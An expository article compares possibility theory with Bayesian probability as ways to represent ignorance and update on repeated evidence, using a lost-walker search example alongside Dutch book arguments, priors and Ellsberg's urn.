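# Possibility theory and probability as ways to represent ignorance and learn from repeated evidence

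## What probability and possibility distributions say

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of uncertainty and an alternative to probability theory. Both theories describe the beliefs of someone who does not know which of several states of the world is true, and both assign each state a number between 0 and 1. In a probability distribution, the numbers add up to 1. In a possibility distribution, each number measures how far the evidence leaves that state open, so the numbers need not add up to 1, and several states, or all of them, can have the top value at once. Statisticians, computer scientists and risk analysts work with both theories, but they disagree about which better represents ignorance and about what follows for an agent that starts out ignorant and learns from evidence piece by piece.

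Suppose a searcher is looking for a lost walker who is in exactly one of three mountain huts. There are then three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, one for each hut. A state is one of a list of ways the world might be, exactly one of which must be true. At the start, the searcher has no information about which hut the walker is in. Every few minutes, a drone with a heat camera passes over one of the huts and sends back a reading. The readings are noisy, since a warm patch may be a sheep and a cold roof may just be well insulated. The searcher needs a way to represent this initial lack of information and to update that representation with each reading.

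A probability distribution p gives each state a number of at least 0, and the numbers sum to 1. A proposition, such as "the walker is in hut 1 or hut 2", amounts to the set A of states in which it holds, and its probability is a sum:

P(A) = the sum of p(s) over the states s in A.

A searcher with no reason to favour any of the three huts will usually give each a probability of 1/3, which is the flat probability distribution. "Hut 1 or hut 2" then has probability 2/3.

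A possibility distribution π gives each state a grade from 0 to 1, and at least one state must have grade 1. In *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, Dubois and Prade (2015) define 0 to mean that the state is impossible and 1 to mean that it is totally possible, with nothing counting against it. At least one state must have grade 1 because the list of states is complete. One of them is the actual world, so evidence against all of them would be inconsistent. Complete knowledge is grade 1 for a single state and 0 for the others, and complete ignorance is grade 1 for every state, which is called the flat possibility distribution.

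Each proposition then has two numbers attached to it:

Possibility: Π(A) = the largest π(s) among the states s in A.

Necessity: N(A) = 1 − the largest π(s) among the states s outside A.

The possibility of A, Π(A), is the degree to which A is consistent with what the agent knows, and the necessity of A, N(A), is the degree to which that knowledge entails A. *Distributed Possibilistic Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lawry, Crosscombe and Harvey, 2020) measures the level of ignorance about A as the difference Π(A) − N(A), the ignorance gap. Under the flat possibility distribution, this gap is 1, its maximum, for every proposition that is neither certain nor contradictory.

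### The maximum in place of the sum

The two theories differ mathematically in one operation. Martin's (2025) review of statistical methods built on possibility, *Possibilistic inferential models*, states that possibility theory optimises where probability theory integrates. With three huts, this means that possibility theory takes the largest of a few numbers instead of adding them.

The probability of "not A" is always 1 − P(A), so a single number settles both. Because possibility uses a maximum instead of a sum, at least one of A and "not A" always has possibility 1, and both can. This is why possibility theory needs the second number, N(A). N(A) can rise above 0 only when Π(A) is 1, so an agent can be somewhat certain only of what is fully possible. The ignorance gap is the smaller of Π(A) and Π(not A).

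Lawry and colleagues use the grades 1, 0.8 and 0.7, which for the searcher would mean no evidence against hut 1, a little against hut 2 and slightly more against hut 3. They compute the gap for single states, and the same subtraction gives the gap for pairs of states.

| Proposition | Possibility | Necessity | Ignorance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| s₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| s₃ | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
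| s₁ or s₂ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| s₁ or s₃ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| s₂ or s₃ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The necessity of s₁ is 0.2 because the most possible alternative, hut 2, has grade 0.8. "Hut 1 or hut 2" has necessity 0.3, since the only alternative is hut 3, with grade 0.7. "Hut 2 or hut 3" has necessity 0 because it leaves out the one hut with no evidence against it. A proposition and its negation always have the same gap between possibility and necessity (0.8 for both s₁ and "s₂ or s₃"), as they should, because not knowing whether the walker is in hut 1 is the same as not knowing whether the walker is somewhere else.

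The maximum rule applies to "or" but not to "and". "Hut 1 or hut 3" has possibility 1 and "hut 2 or hut 3" has possibility 0.8, but the only state in both is s₃, whose possibility is 0.7, lower than either. Necessity has a corresponding rule for "and" but not for "or". The necessity of a conjunction is the smaller of the two necessities. For example, "hut 1 or hut 2" has necessity 0.3 and "hut 1 or hut 3" has necessity 0.2, so s₁, the only state in both, has necessity 0.2.

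### The same grades as weighted sets and as bounds

A grade of 0.8 is hard to interpret by itself. There are two translations that give it a firmer meaning, and both use probability.

The first starts from the steps between successive grades. From 1 down to 0.8 is a step of 0.2, and only s₁ lies above it. From 0.8 to 0.7 is a step of 0.1, with s₁ and s₂ above it, and from 0.7 to 0 is a step of 0.7, with all three states above it. So the distribution is equivalent to three sets with weights:

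- {s₁} has weight 0.2
- {s₁, s₂} has weight 0.1
- {s₁, s₂, s₃} has weight 0.7

The sets are nested, and their weights sum to 1. Dubois and Prade define a set's weight as the probability that the agent knows only that the set contains the true state, which is different from the probability of the set. Suppose a passing hiker shouted something to the searcher over the wind. The searcher thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the words were "hut 1", a 0.1 chance that they were "hut 1 or hut 2", and a 0.7 chance that they had nothing to do with the walker. "Hut 1 or hut 2" then has weight 0.1 but necessity 0.3, because the message "hut 1" would establish it too.

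The weights reproduce all the numbers in the table. The necessity of a proposition is the total weight of the sets that lie wholly inside it, and its possibility is the total weight of the sets that overlap it. The grade of s₂, for example, is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8.

Belief functions generalize this representation by allowing weighted sets that are not nested. A belief function is equivalent to a possibility distribution only when its sets are nested. For example, a belief function might put weight 0.5 on {s₁, s₂} and 0.5 on {s₂, s₃}. Both sets overlap "hut 1 or hut 3", so the total weight consistent with that proposition is 1. But s₁ and s₃ each have only 0.5, so the maximum rule would give the proposition 0.5. A possibility distribution therefore cannot represent this evidence exactly.

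The second translation treats possibility and necessity as upper and lower probabilities. It uses the set of all probability distributions P for which P(A) is at most Π(A) for every proposition A. For the searcher, this requires only that hut 3 has probability at most 0.7 and that huts 2 and 3 together have at most 0.8. Hut 1 therefore has probability at least 0.2, which is its necessity. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, give the general result that Π(A) and N(A) are the highest and lowest values of P(A) across the set.

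The set contains the flat probability distribution, 1/3 for each hut. It also contains 0.2, 0.8 and 0, which makes hut 2 four times as probable as hut 1 even though hut 1 has the higher grade. The order of the grades therefore does not fix the order of the probabilities, and reading 1, 0.8 and 0.7 as "hut 1 is the most likely" adds an assumption. Dubois and Prade concede that the set contains "arguably too many" distributions. To place a bet, the searcher has to pick one of them, such as the betting probabilities of about 0.48, 0.28 and 0.23 that Lawry and colleagues derive from these grades.

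### Ignorance, imprecision and randomness

Three different situations can all leave the searcher unable to name the hut.

In one case, the walker chose a hut by a fair draw of lots, and the searcher knows this. A probability of 1/3 for each hut then describes the draw, and the searcher knows everything there is to know about how the walker chose.

Another situation is ignorance, in which the searcher knows nothing at the start of the search about how the walker chose. Martin describes ignorance by how an ignorant person would answer when asked for the probability that the truth lies in some set of candidates. The answer is "between 0 and 1" for every set except the empty one and the full list. The flat possibility distribution gives this answer because it allows every probability distribution. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) argues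 that no single distribution, however diffuse, can represent this whole set, since the set also includes distributions that are not diffuse.

Suppose instead that a reliable warden reports a light in one of the two nearer huts, 1 or 2, but can't tell which. The report is certain but imprecise, so the grades of huts 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 0. The ignorance gap for "hut 1 or hut 2" is now 0, while the gap for hut 1 alone is still 1. If the searcher is certain of the report only to degree 0.6, the grade of hut 3 rises from 0 to 0.4. This is equivalent to putting a weight of 0.6 on the set of the two nearer huts and 0.4 on the set of all three. According to Dubois and Prade, the size of the sets reflects the imprecision of the information and the weights reflect its uncertainty.

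The flat probability distribution fits the fair draw exactly, but a searcher who also uses it for ignorance represents both situations the same way. Possibility theory has the converse problem, which its advocates mention less often. At least one grade must be 1, so a distribution that treats three huts alike must give all of them grade 1, whatever the reason for treating them alike. A searcher who knows that the draw was fair therefore ends up with the same possibility distribution as one who knows nothing, and loses the information that the draw was fair. A set of probability distributions, if it could be chosen freely, would distinguish the two cases, because it would contain only the flat distribution for the fair draw and every distribution for ignorance.

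### Direct evidence and likelihood

Once the search has begun, the walker's position is fixed, while the drone's reading varies from one pass to the next. Martin strongly emphasizes this difference between a fixed unknown and a random quantity, and argues that statistical inference concerns fixed unknowns.

A heat reading is direct evidence about the world. A second searcher who says over the radio that it is probably hut 2 is reporting a belief, which may rest on readings that the first searcher has already used. Lawry and colleagues separate evidence from reported beliefs in their model, where agents sample the environment in one step and combine their beliefs with each other in another.

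The likelihood is the probability of a fixed reading as a function of the state. Suppose that the camera shows a warm patch with probability 0.8 over the occupied hut and 0.3 over an empty one. If the drone passes over hut 1 and the camera shows a warm patch, the likelihood is 0.8 for s₁ and 0.3 for each of s₂ and s₃. These three numbers sum to 1.4, and they need not sum to 1 because each assumes a different location for the walker. Martin quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who warned in 1930 that the likelihood "does not obey the laws of probability", though Fisher held that it still gives a rational basis for preferring some values to others.

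If the drone passes over hut 1 again and the patch is warm again, the likelihoods multiply, to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.09. The likelihood for hut 1 is now about seven times that for each alternative, up from less than three times. Multiplying is valid only if the errors in the two readings are independent given the state. A sheep asleep against the wall of hut 1 would cause a warm patch in both readings, so the second would add little to the first.

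Dividing the first set of likelihoods by the largest gives 1, 0.375 and 0.375, which has the form of a possibility distribution. Dubois and Prade list the likelihood function as one interpretation of possibility. Both theories can use the likelihood for learning. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probabilities by the likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1. The closest possibilistic counterpart multiplies the old grades by the likelihood and rescales the results so that the largest is 1.

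### Origins

From the 1940s onwards, the English economist G. L. S. Shackle developed the first full theory of this kind to describe business decisions that nobody can repeat. Shackle measured disbelief in a hypothesis by how surprised a person would be if it came true. Potential surprise runs from zero to a maximum that represents outright rejection, so it is the possibility scale reversed. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) reprints Shackle's 1961 axioms, in which the definitions above are recognisable. The rival answers to a question may all carry zero surprise, and at least one must. The necessity of a hypothesis corresponds to the surprise attached to its denial, which is the smallest surprise attached to any of its rivals.

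Shackle wanted a non-additive measure because lists of hypotheses are seldom complete. The walker may be in none of the three huts. A probability distribution must then include a share for "somewhere else", and nobody knows how large that share should be. Derbyshire explains that in Shackle's scheme, disbelief in one hypothesis has no bearing on disbelief in another, so adding a hypothesis leaves the existing degrees unchanged. This is true of the grades but not of necessity. If "somewhere else" is added with grade 0.9, the necessity of hut 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

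Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, gave possibility theory its name. He came to graded possibility differently, through the meaning of vague statements, in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978). If we know only that John is young, we can grade each possible age by how well it fits the word "young", and 28 gets about 0.7. The paper's best-known example is the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. Three eggs have possibility 1, because Hans could easily eat them, but probability only 0.1, because he nearly always eats two. The example shows clearly how the arithmetic differs, but its grades measure what Hans is able to do. Dubois and Prade point out that this is feasibility, whereas Shackle was concerned with what a person's knowledge leaves open. The searcher's grades measure possibility in Shackle's sense. Dubois and Prade's 1988 book, *Possibility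 Theory*, developed the subject around the pair of possibility and necessity, as a way to represent partial belief without having to start from the meanings of words.

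## The case for a single probability distribution

On the Bayesian view, one number for each proposition is enough, and the searcher needs no separate measure of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* names two rules that most Bayesians accept. Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and they should change by conditioning on new evidence. Objective Bayesians add that the prior, the distribution an agent holds before the evidence comes in, should be flat if the agent has no reason to favour any state. Subjective Bayesians allow any probability distribution as the prior.

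### Prices and sure losses

The best-known argument for the first rule is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses money however things turn out. Imagine a ticket that pays €1 if the walker is in hut 1 and nothing otherwise. For de Finetti, as Dubois, in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, explains, the searcher's degree of belief in hut 1 is the highest price that the searcher would pay for this ticket, on the understanding that the searcher must also sell it at that price. The argument then runs as follows:

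1. For each proposition, the searcher's degree of belief sets a single price at which the searcher will buy or sell a €1 ticket.
2. If the prices break a law of probability, some set of trades at those prices gives the searcher a certain loss.
3. If the prices obey the laws, no finite set of trades does so.
4. Beliefs that make a certain loss look acceptable are defective.
5. So degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

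Step 2 is a theorem with a short proof. A buyer who pays more than €1 for a ticket loses money in every case, and so does a seller who accepts a price below zero. A ticket on something certain must cost exactly €1, because anyone who sells it for less pays out more than they took. The remaining law is additivity. Suppose the searcher prices hut 1 at €0.30, hut 2 at €0.30, and "hut 1 or hut 2" at €0.50. An opponent sells the searcher the two single tickets for €0.60 and buys the combined ticket for €0.50. If the walker is in hut 1 or hut 2, the searcher collects €1 and pays out €1. If the walker is in hut 3, no ticket pays. The searcher loses €0.10 either way. If the combined price were above €0.60, the opponent would reverse the trades. Step 3 is the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955.

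Step 4 is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the searcher can refuse to bet, and that the same faulty prices would give the searcher a guaranteed gain if the opponent took the other side. Two bets can also be acceptable separately but not together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet, but not $4 on both. The more persuasive reading, which goes back to Ramsey, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. The two single tickets together pay exactly what the combined ticket pays, so a person who values them differently is valuing the same thing in two ways.

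In the comparison with possibility theory, the weak point is step 1, which assumes that the agent has a single price for each ticket. Dubois describes an alternative from the statistician Peter Walley, in which the agent has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and the second may exceed the first. With the grades 1, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three huts, the searcher would buy the ticket on hut 1 for at most €0.20, its necessity, and sell it for at least €1, its possibility. Nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices. They are the lowest and highest values across a set of probability distributions, so every trade is fair or favourable according to each distribution in the set. The Dutch book argument therefore shows only that anyone who quotes single prices needs a probability distribution. A Bayesian can reply that people often have to choose anyway, since the searcher must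 set off towards one hut or another.

### Learning by conditioning

To condition on evidence E, an agent replaces the probability of each proposition A with its probability given E:

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Any state that E rules out drops to probability zero, and the probabilities of the other states keep their ratios to each other. Bayes' rule applies this to the searcher's heat readings. With a flat prior over the huts, a warm patch over hut 1 has probability (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.3) = 7/15. The probability that the walker is in hut 1 and the patch is warm is 4/15. After a warm reading, hut 1 should therefore have probability (4/15) / (7/15) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

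A Dutch book argument supports this rule too. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Suppose the searcher plans to raise hut 1 only to 0.5 after a warm reading. Before the flight, an opponent sells the searcher three tickets at prices that the searcher considers fair:

- €210 if the reading is warm and the walker is in hut 1, for €56
- €120 if the reading is cold, for €64
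- €15 if the reading is warm, for €7

The searcher has paid €127. If the reading is cold, the searcher collects €120 and loses €7. If it is warm, the third ticket pays €15, and the first becomes a plain bet on hut 1 that pays €210 if it wins. Given the new belief, the searcher values this bet at €105 and sells it back to the opponent at that price. The searcher has again received €120 in total and lost €7.

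The opponent can set this trap only if they know the searcher's plan before the flight. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen noted that someone who ends up at 0.5 without a fixed plan escapes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument is a reason against committing in advance to a rule other than conditioning, which does not prove that everyone must condition.

### A prior for someone who knows nothing

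In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that equal reasons call for equal probabilities. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the rule a firmer basis in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), which starts from the requirement that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. If someone swaps the number plates on huts 1 and 2, a searcher who knows nothing about either faces the same problem as before, so the two probabilities must be equal. Applying the same argument to the other pairs gives each hut a probability of 1/3.

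Often an agent knows something, but not enough to settle the distribution. For these cases, Jaynes recommends the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the information, where the entropy is

H = − the sum of p(s) log p(s) over all the states s.

Entropy is greatest when the probabilities are equal, so with no information the maximum-entropy distribution is again the flat one. Suppose instead that the huts stand 1, 2 and 3 km from the road, and that a logbook records only the average distance past walkers went, 2.5 km. Many distributions have this average, including one that puts 1/2 on each of the two farther huts. The maximum-entropy distribution is about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, with the probabilities rising by a constant factor of about 2.3. Unlike the half-and-half distribution, it does not exclude the nearest hut, and nothing in the logbook justifies excluding it.

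### A coin of unknown bias

For repeated evidence, the standard example is a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads. The agent needs a distribution over every value of θ from 0 to 1, and the usual choice is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1).

Beta(1, 1) is flat over θ, and larger equal values of a and b concentrate the density around 1/2. If n tosses produce s heads, the likelihood of θ is θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n−s). Multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents, so learning from the tosses means adding the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b, which gives Beta(a + s, b + n − s).

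To predict the next toss, the agent averages θ over the new distribution. With the flat prior, this average is the integral of θ^(s+1) (1 − θ)^(n−s) divided by the integral of θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s). For whole numbers p and q, the integral of θ^p (1 − θ)^q from 0 to 1 is p! q! / (p + q + 1)!. The first integral is therefore (s+1)! (n−s)! / (n+2)!, and the second is s! (n−s)! / (n+1)!. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

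probability that the next toss is heads = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For a general Beta prior, the prediction is (s + a) / (n + a + b). Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise and calculated that, after 1,826,213 days on which the sun rose, the odds are 1,826,214 to 1 that it will rise tomorrow (quoted in Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026, *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*). The rule is for people who know only the count, and Laplace added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

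The rule is attractive partly because it never reaches certainty. The proportion of heads so far, s/n, gives probability 1 to another head after a single head, whereas Laplace's rule gives 2/3. Jaynes thought the rule could be too cautious. A chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and sees one sample dissolve in water will infer that the whole jar is soluble. Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve, and just 0.02 that the next 98 all will.

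### Flat over which quantity

The principle of indifference gives an answer only after we list the possible states, and different lists give different answers. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats an example from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing else, so the principle gives France a probability of 1/3. If we list the options as France and the British Isles, France gets 1/2.

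Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose a square's side is between 0 and 1 metre long. If the prior is flat over the side length, the probability that the side is below 1/2 metre is 1/2. But the side is below 1/2 metre exactly when the area is below 1/4 square metre, so a prior that is flat over the area gives the same event a probability of 1/4.

The choice of prior can also determine whether an agent learns at all. For two tosses of a coin, a flat prior over the four possible sequences gives each 1/4, so after one head the probability of a second is still 1/2. The flat prior over θ gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed sequence, so one head raises the probability of another to 2/3. The LessWrong post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* gives the general case, taken from Jaynes, of a robot that assigns equal probability to every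 sequence of N outcomes and stays at 1/2 whatever it observes. The flat prior over sequences amounts to certainty that the coin is fair, even though both priors look like ignorance.

Jaynes's answer was to be indifferent between problems instead of between events. Someone who does not know the scale of a length should have the same prior whether the ruler shows inches or centimetres. Only a density proportional to 1/x meets this condition, and it gives the same probabilities whether we apply it to the side of a square or to its area. If the side is known to lie between 1 and 4 cm, this prior gives probability 1/2 to a side below 2 cm. A flat prior over the side gives 1/3, and a flat prior over the area gives 1/5.

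The repair works less well for the square with a side between 0 and 1 metre. The integral of 1/x down to zero is infinite, so a density proportional to 1/x gives a probability distribution only if we set a smallest side. The probability that the side is below 1/2 metre is about 0.85 with a minimum of 1 cm and about 0.90 with a minimum of 1 mm. Jaynes accepted that such priors are idealisations, but replied that in practice we always know something about the scale.

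Norton's more serious objection is that ignorance can supply too many symmetries. Take a quantity x between 0 and 1 about which we know nothing more. Replacing x with 1 − x leaves the problem unchanged, so the probability below any point X must equal the probability above 1 − X. Like the first replacement, replacing x with 1 − √(2x − x²) maps the range onto itself and undoes itself when repeated, so the probability below X must also equal the probability above a second, different point. The stretch between the two points then has probability zero. This holds for every X, so no probability is left anywhere in the range. Norton notes that Jaynes conceded in 1973 that a problem can leave so much unspecified that no distribution satisfies every symmetry. Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution, which leaves open alternatives such as the flat possibility distribution.

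Reference priors avoid this difficulty by starting from the experiment. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) defines a prior that depends only on the assumed model and is the least informative in an information-theoretic sense. Roughly, it is the prior under which the data are expected to add the most information. For a fixed number of coin tosses, the reference prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which Harold Jeffreys had recommended in 1946. If the plan is instead to toss the coin until a fixed number of heads appears, the reference prior is different, even though the coin is the same. This dependence on the plan is acceptable if the prior is a convention for reporting results, but odd if it is meant to describe what someone knows about the coin.

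These proposals also give different predictions from the same data. After ten heads in ten tosses, the next head has probability 0.917 with the flat prior and 0.955 with Jeffreys's. Jaynes's own prior for complete ignorance of θ, proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), leads to essentially all the weight being on θ = 1 after those tosses. Martin and colleagues ask how two priors can both express ignorance if they give different answers from the same data. Jaynes's answer was that they express different states of knowledge. On his account, the flat prior suits someone who knows that both outcomes are possible, since his own prior becomes flat after one head and one tail. Subjective Bayesians can avoid the dispute by denying that there is a correct prior for ignorance, but they can then no longer claim that ignorance has one proper representation.

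### The fair coin and the unknown coin

Keynes used two urns of ten balls each to show that probabilities can be equal even when one is based on known chances and the other on ignorance. The first urn holds five white and five black balls, and the second holds white and black balls in an unknown ratio. The principle of indifference assigns a probability of 1/2 to drawing white from either urn, although we know much more about the first.

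The Bayesian reply is that the two states of knowledge differ one level up, in the distribution over biases. For a coin that a laboratory has tested at length, an agent might use Beta(500, 500), and for a coin from a stranger's pocket, Beta(1, 1). Both predict heads with probability 1/2, but the standard deviation of θ is about 0.016 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. A run of heads separates them:

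| Heads in a row | Prediction from Beta(1, 1) | Prediction from Beta(500, 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.545 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.750 |

The sum a + b measures how much evidence supports the probability of 1/2. The tested coin would need 5,000 heads in a row to reach the 0.917 probability of heads that the unknown coin reaches after ten. So a single probability distribution can represent the amount of evidence as well as its direction, if it covers the coin's possible biases and not just the next toss.

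This is a good reply for coins, but it has two limits. The first is that the higher-level distribution needs its own prior, so we again have to choose which possibilities to treat as equally likely. For Keynes's second urn, we could give equal probability to each of the eleven possible numbers of white balls. If we then draw a white ball and put it back, the probability that the next ball is white becomes 0.7. If we instead start by giving equal probability to every way of colouring the ten individual balls, the same draw raises that probability to only 0.55.

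The other limit is that the difference appears only through learning. Before the first toss, a bet on heads has the same price for both coins. With the huts, the difference never appears, even after many readings, because the walker chose only once. Whether the 1/3 came from a lottery or from ignorance, a warm reading over hut 1 raises its probability to 4/7, and every later reading also has the same effect in both cases. A Bayesian can take this as a sign that the distinction makes no difference to what the searcher should do, and those who want to keep it have to explain what else it is for.

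### Ellsberg's urn

Many people do treat the two kinds of 1/2 differently when they bet. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can win a prize by betting on red or on black, and most people choose red. You then choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and one on "black or yellow". Most people choose "black or yellow", which they know covers 60 of the 90 balls.

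No probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). A distribution over the unknown proportion doesn't resolve the conflict, because it still gives each bet a single average probability of winning. Dubois says the result empirically refutes the idea that people without information choose by a single subjective probability.

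Bayesians can accept the finding and deny that it bears on their theory. People also make mistakes in arithmetic, and a theory of how to reason does not have to reproduce them. Bayesians can add that the pair of choices looks like a mistake, because yellow wins in both of the second bets and so should not affect which is better. The counter-argument is that adding yellow changes how much the bettor knows. The number of winning balls for the bet on black goes from somewhere between 0 and 60 to exactly 60, while for the bet on red it goes from exactly 30 to somewhere between 30 and 90. A cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning will make the common choices, since that chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the first pair, and 1/3 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow in the second.

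Neither the behaviour alone nor the Dutch book argument can settle whether such caution is rational. The cautious person has a gap between buying and selling prices, and step 1 of the argument assumes there is no such gap.

### When the prior stops mattering

Disputes about priors matter less when there is a lot of data. After n tosses, the prediction from a Beta(a, b) prior is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the observed proportion of heads, with weights proportional to a + b and n, so the prior has little effect once n is much larger than a + b. Suppose that 70% of tosses land heads. After 100 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.696 with a Beta(1, 1) prior and 0.518 with a Beta(500, 500) prior. After 10,000 tosses the probabilities are 0.700 and 0.682, and after a million they agree to three decimal places.

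More generally, according to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, two Bayesians who share their evidence can each be certain that their distributions will merge as it accumulates, provided that their priors give probability zero to the same events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theorems show only that the agents are certain their distributions will merge, which does not guarantee that they will. The theorems also concern the long run, and merging may take too long to be useful.

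The condition about zero matters because conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. An agent who is certain that a coin is fair will still predict 1/2 after a thousand heads. If the agent instead gives probability 0.99 to an exactly fair coin and 0.01 to a coin with a flat prior over θ, ten heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to about 0.48 and the prediction for the next toss to 0.70. Beta(500, 500), which also describes a coin that is almost certainly close to fair, gives 0.505 after the same ten heads. Priors that seem similar can therefore lead to very different predictions after surprising evidence.

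Priors also persist when two hypotheses give the data the same probability, because conditioning then leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The philosopher Karl Popper called this result "shattering", and Martin and colleagues repeat his example of Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which he took to fit the evidence of 1917 equally well. A Bayesian's preference between them at that date would have come entirely from the prior. Bayesians can answer that evidence should not favour either theory if it fits both equally well.

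The searcher would have the same problem if the drone could fly only over hut 1. Its readings would settle whether the walker is there, but they would be just as likely if the walker were in hut 2 as in hut 3. A searcher who began with equal probabilities for those two huts would keep them equal, and a colleague who began by thinking hut 3 twice as probable as hut 2 would still think so after any number of flights. They would come to agree on the relative probabilities only if someone looked at hut 2 or hut 3.

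## The case for possibility as a representation of ignorance

A Bayesian searcher has to give huts 2 and 3 some ratio of probabilities, however little the searcher knows about them. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and their collaborators think that a representation of belief should leave a question open when the evidence does. They argue that possibility distributions can do this, unlike single probability distributions.

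On their view, belief in a proposition and disbelief in it are separate quantities. The searcher's belief that the walker is in hut 1 is N(s₁), and the disbelief is N(not s₁), the necessity of the opposite. If both are low, the searcher is ignorant about hut 1. In probability theory, each quantity determines the other, since P(not A) = 1 − P(A). A low probability for A may come from strong evidence against A or just from a lack of evidence for it. Dubois, in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, calls this the main issue with relying on one probability distribution.

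*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) quotes an account of this problem from the designers of MYCIN, an early computer program for diagnosing bacterial infections. A medical expert agreed that three observations made it 0.7 probable that an organism was a streptococcus, but was uneasy about giving a probability of 0.3 to its not being one, since the observations were not evidence against streptococcus at all. In possibility theory the expert could give streptococcus grade 1 and the alternatives grade 0.3, which makes the necessity of streptococcus 0.7 and the necessity of its denial 0. Cheeseman thinks the puzzle comes from ignoring the prior. If streptococcus had a prior probability of 0.01, the observations raised it to 0.7 and cut the probability of its denial from 0.99 to 0.3, so they counted entirely in its favour. This is a good answer if the expert has a prior, but it does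 not help someone who is ignorant and doubts that any prior is the right one.

*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013), written in 1988 as a reply to Cheeseman, draws the states of belief about a proposition A as a triangle. The horizontal axis measures belief in A, the vertical axis measures belief in "not A", and the two cannot add up to more than 1. The corners are certainty of A, certainty of "not A", and total ignorance, where both beliefs are 0. Probabilities lie along the side opposite the ignorance corner, with a fair coin at its midpoint. Possibility distributions lie along the two sides that meet at the ignorance corner, because at least one of the two beliefs, which possibility theory calls necessities, is always 0. Possibility theory can therefore represent ignorance, but not evidence that supports both A and "not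 A". Belief functions can also represent the interior of the triangle, which neither probability nor possibility theory can, for instance a belief of 0.3 in A and 0.2 in "not A" with the rest uncommitted.

### Ignorance without counting

Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, require that ignorance about a proposition not depend on how many situations make it true, since that number depends on the language we use to describe them. Flat probability distributions violate this requirement, as Keynes's example of the man from France or the British Isles showed. In a similar example from Dubois, the probability of life on other planets rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when we split "life" into "animal life" and "plant life only".

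The flat possibility distribution avoids this because the maximum of several 1s is still 1. Life has possibility 1 and necessity 0 whether we list it as one state or as two. Grades below 1 also stay the same when a state is split, provided each part gets the grade of the whole.

A change of scale does not affect the possibility representation of ignorance either. A probability density that is flat over the possible side lengths of a square is not flat over its possible areas, because probability attaches to intervals and squaring stretches some intervals more than others. A possibility grade attaches to a single value, so the grade of a side of 1/2 metre becomes the grade of an area of 1/4 square metre. If every side length has grade 1, so does every area.

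Dubois and Prade also give a short proof that no probability distribution can give all unknown propositions the same probability. With three huts, six propositions are neither certain nor impossible, three that name one hut and three that name two. If s₁ and "s₁ or s₂" had equal probability, s₂ would have probability 0. The same argument applies to the other huts, but the three huts cannot all have probability 0. The flat possibility distribution gives all six propositions the same degree of possibility.

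### Ruling out no more than the evidence does

Possibility distributions can be ordered by how informative they are. One distribution is at least as informative as another if it gives every state an equal or lower grade. For example, the grades (1, 0.5, 0.2) are more informative than (1, 0.8, 0.7). The more informative distribution gives every proposition an equal or lower possibility and an equal or higher necessity. The flat possibility distribution is the least informative because its grades are all 1, the maximum. Some pairs can't be ranked, such as (1, 0.8, 0.7) and (1, 0.7, 0.8). *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001) lists three ways to compare the informativeness of belief functions, and all three reduce to this order when the weighted sets are nested.

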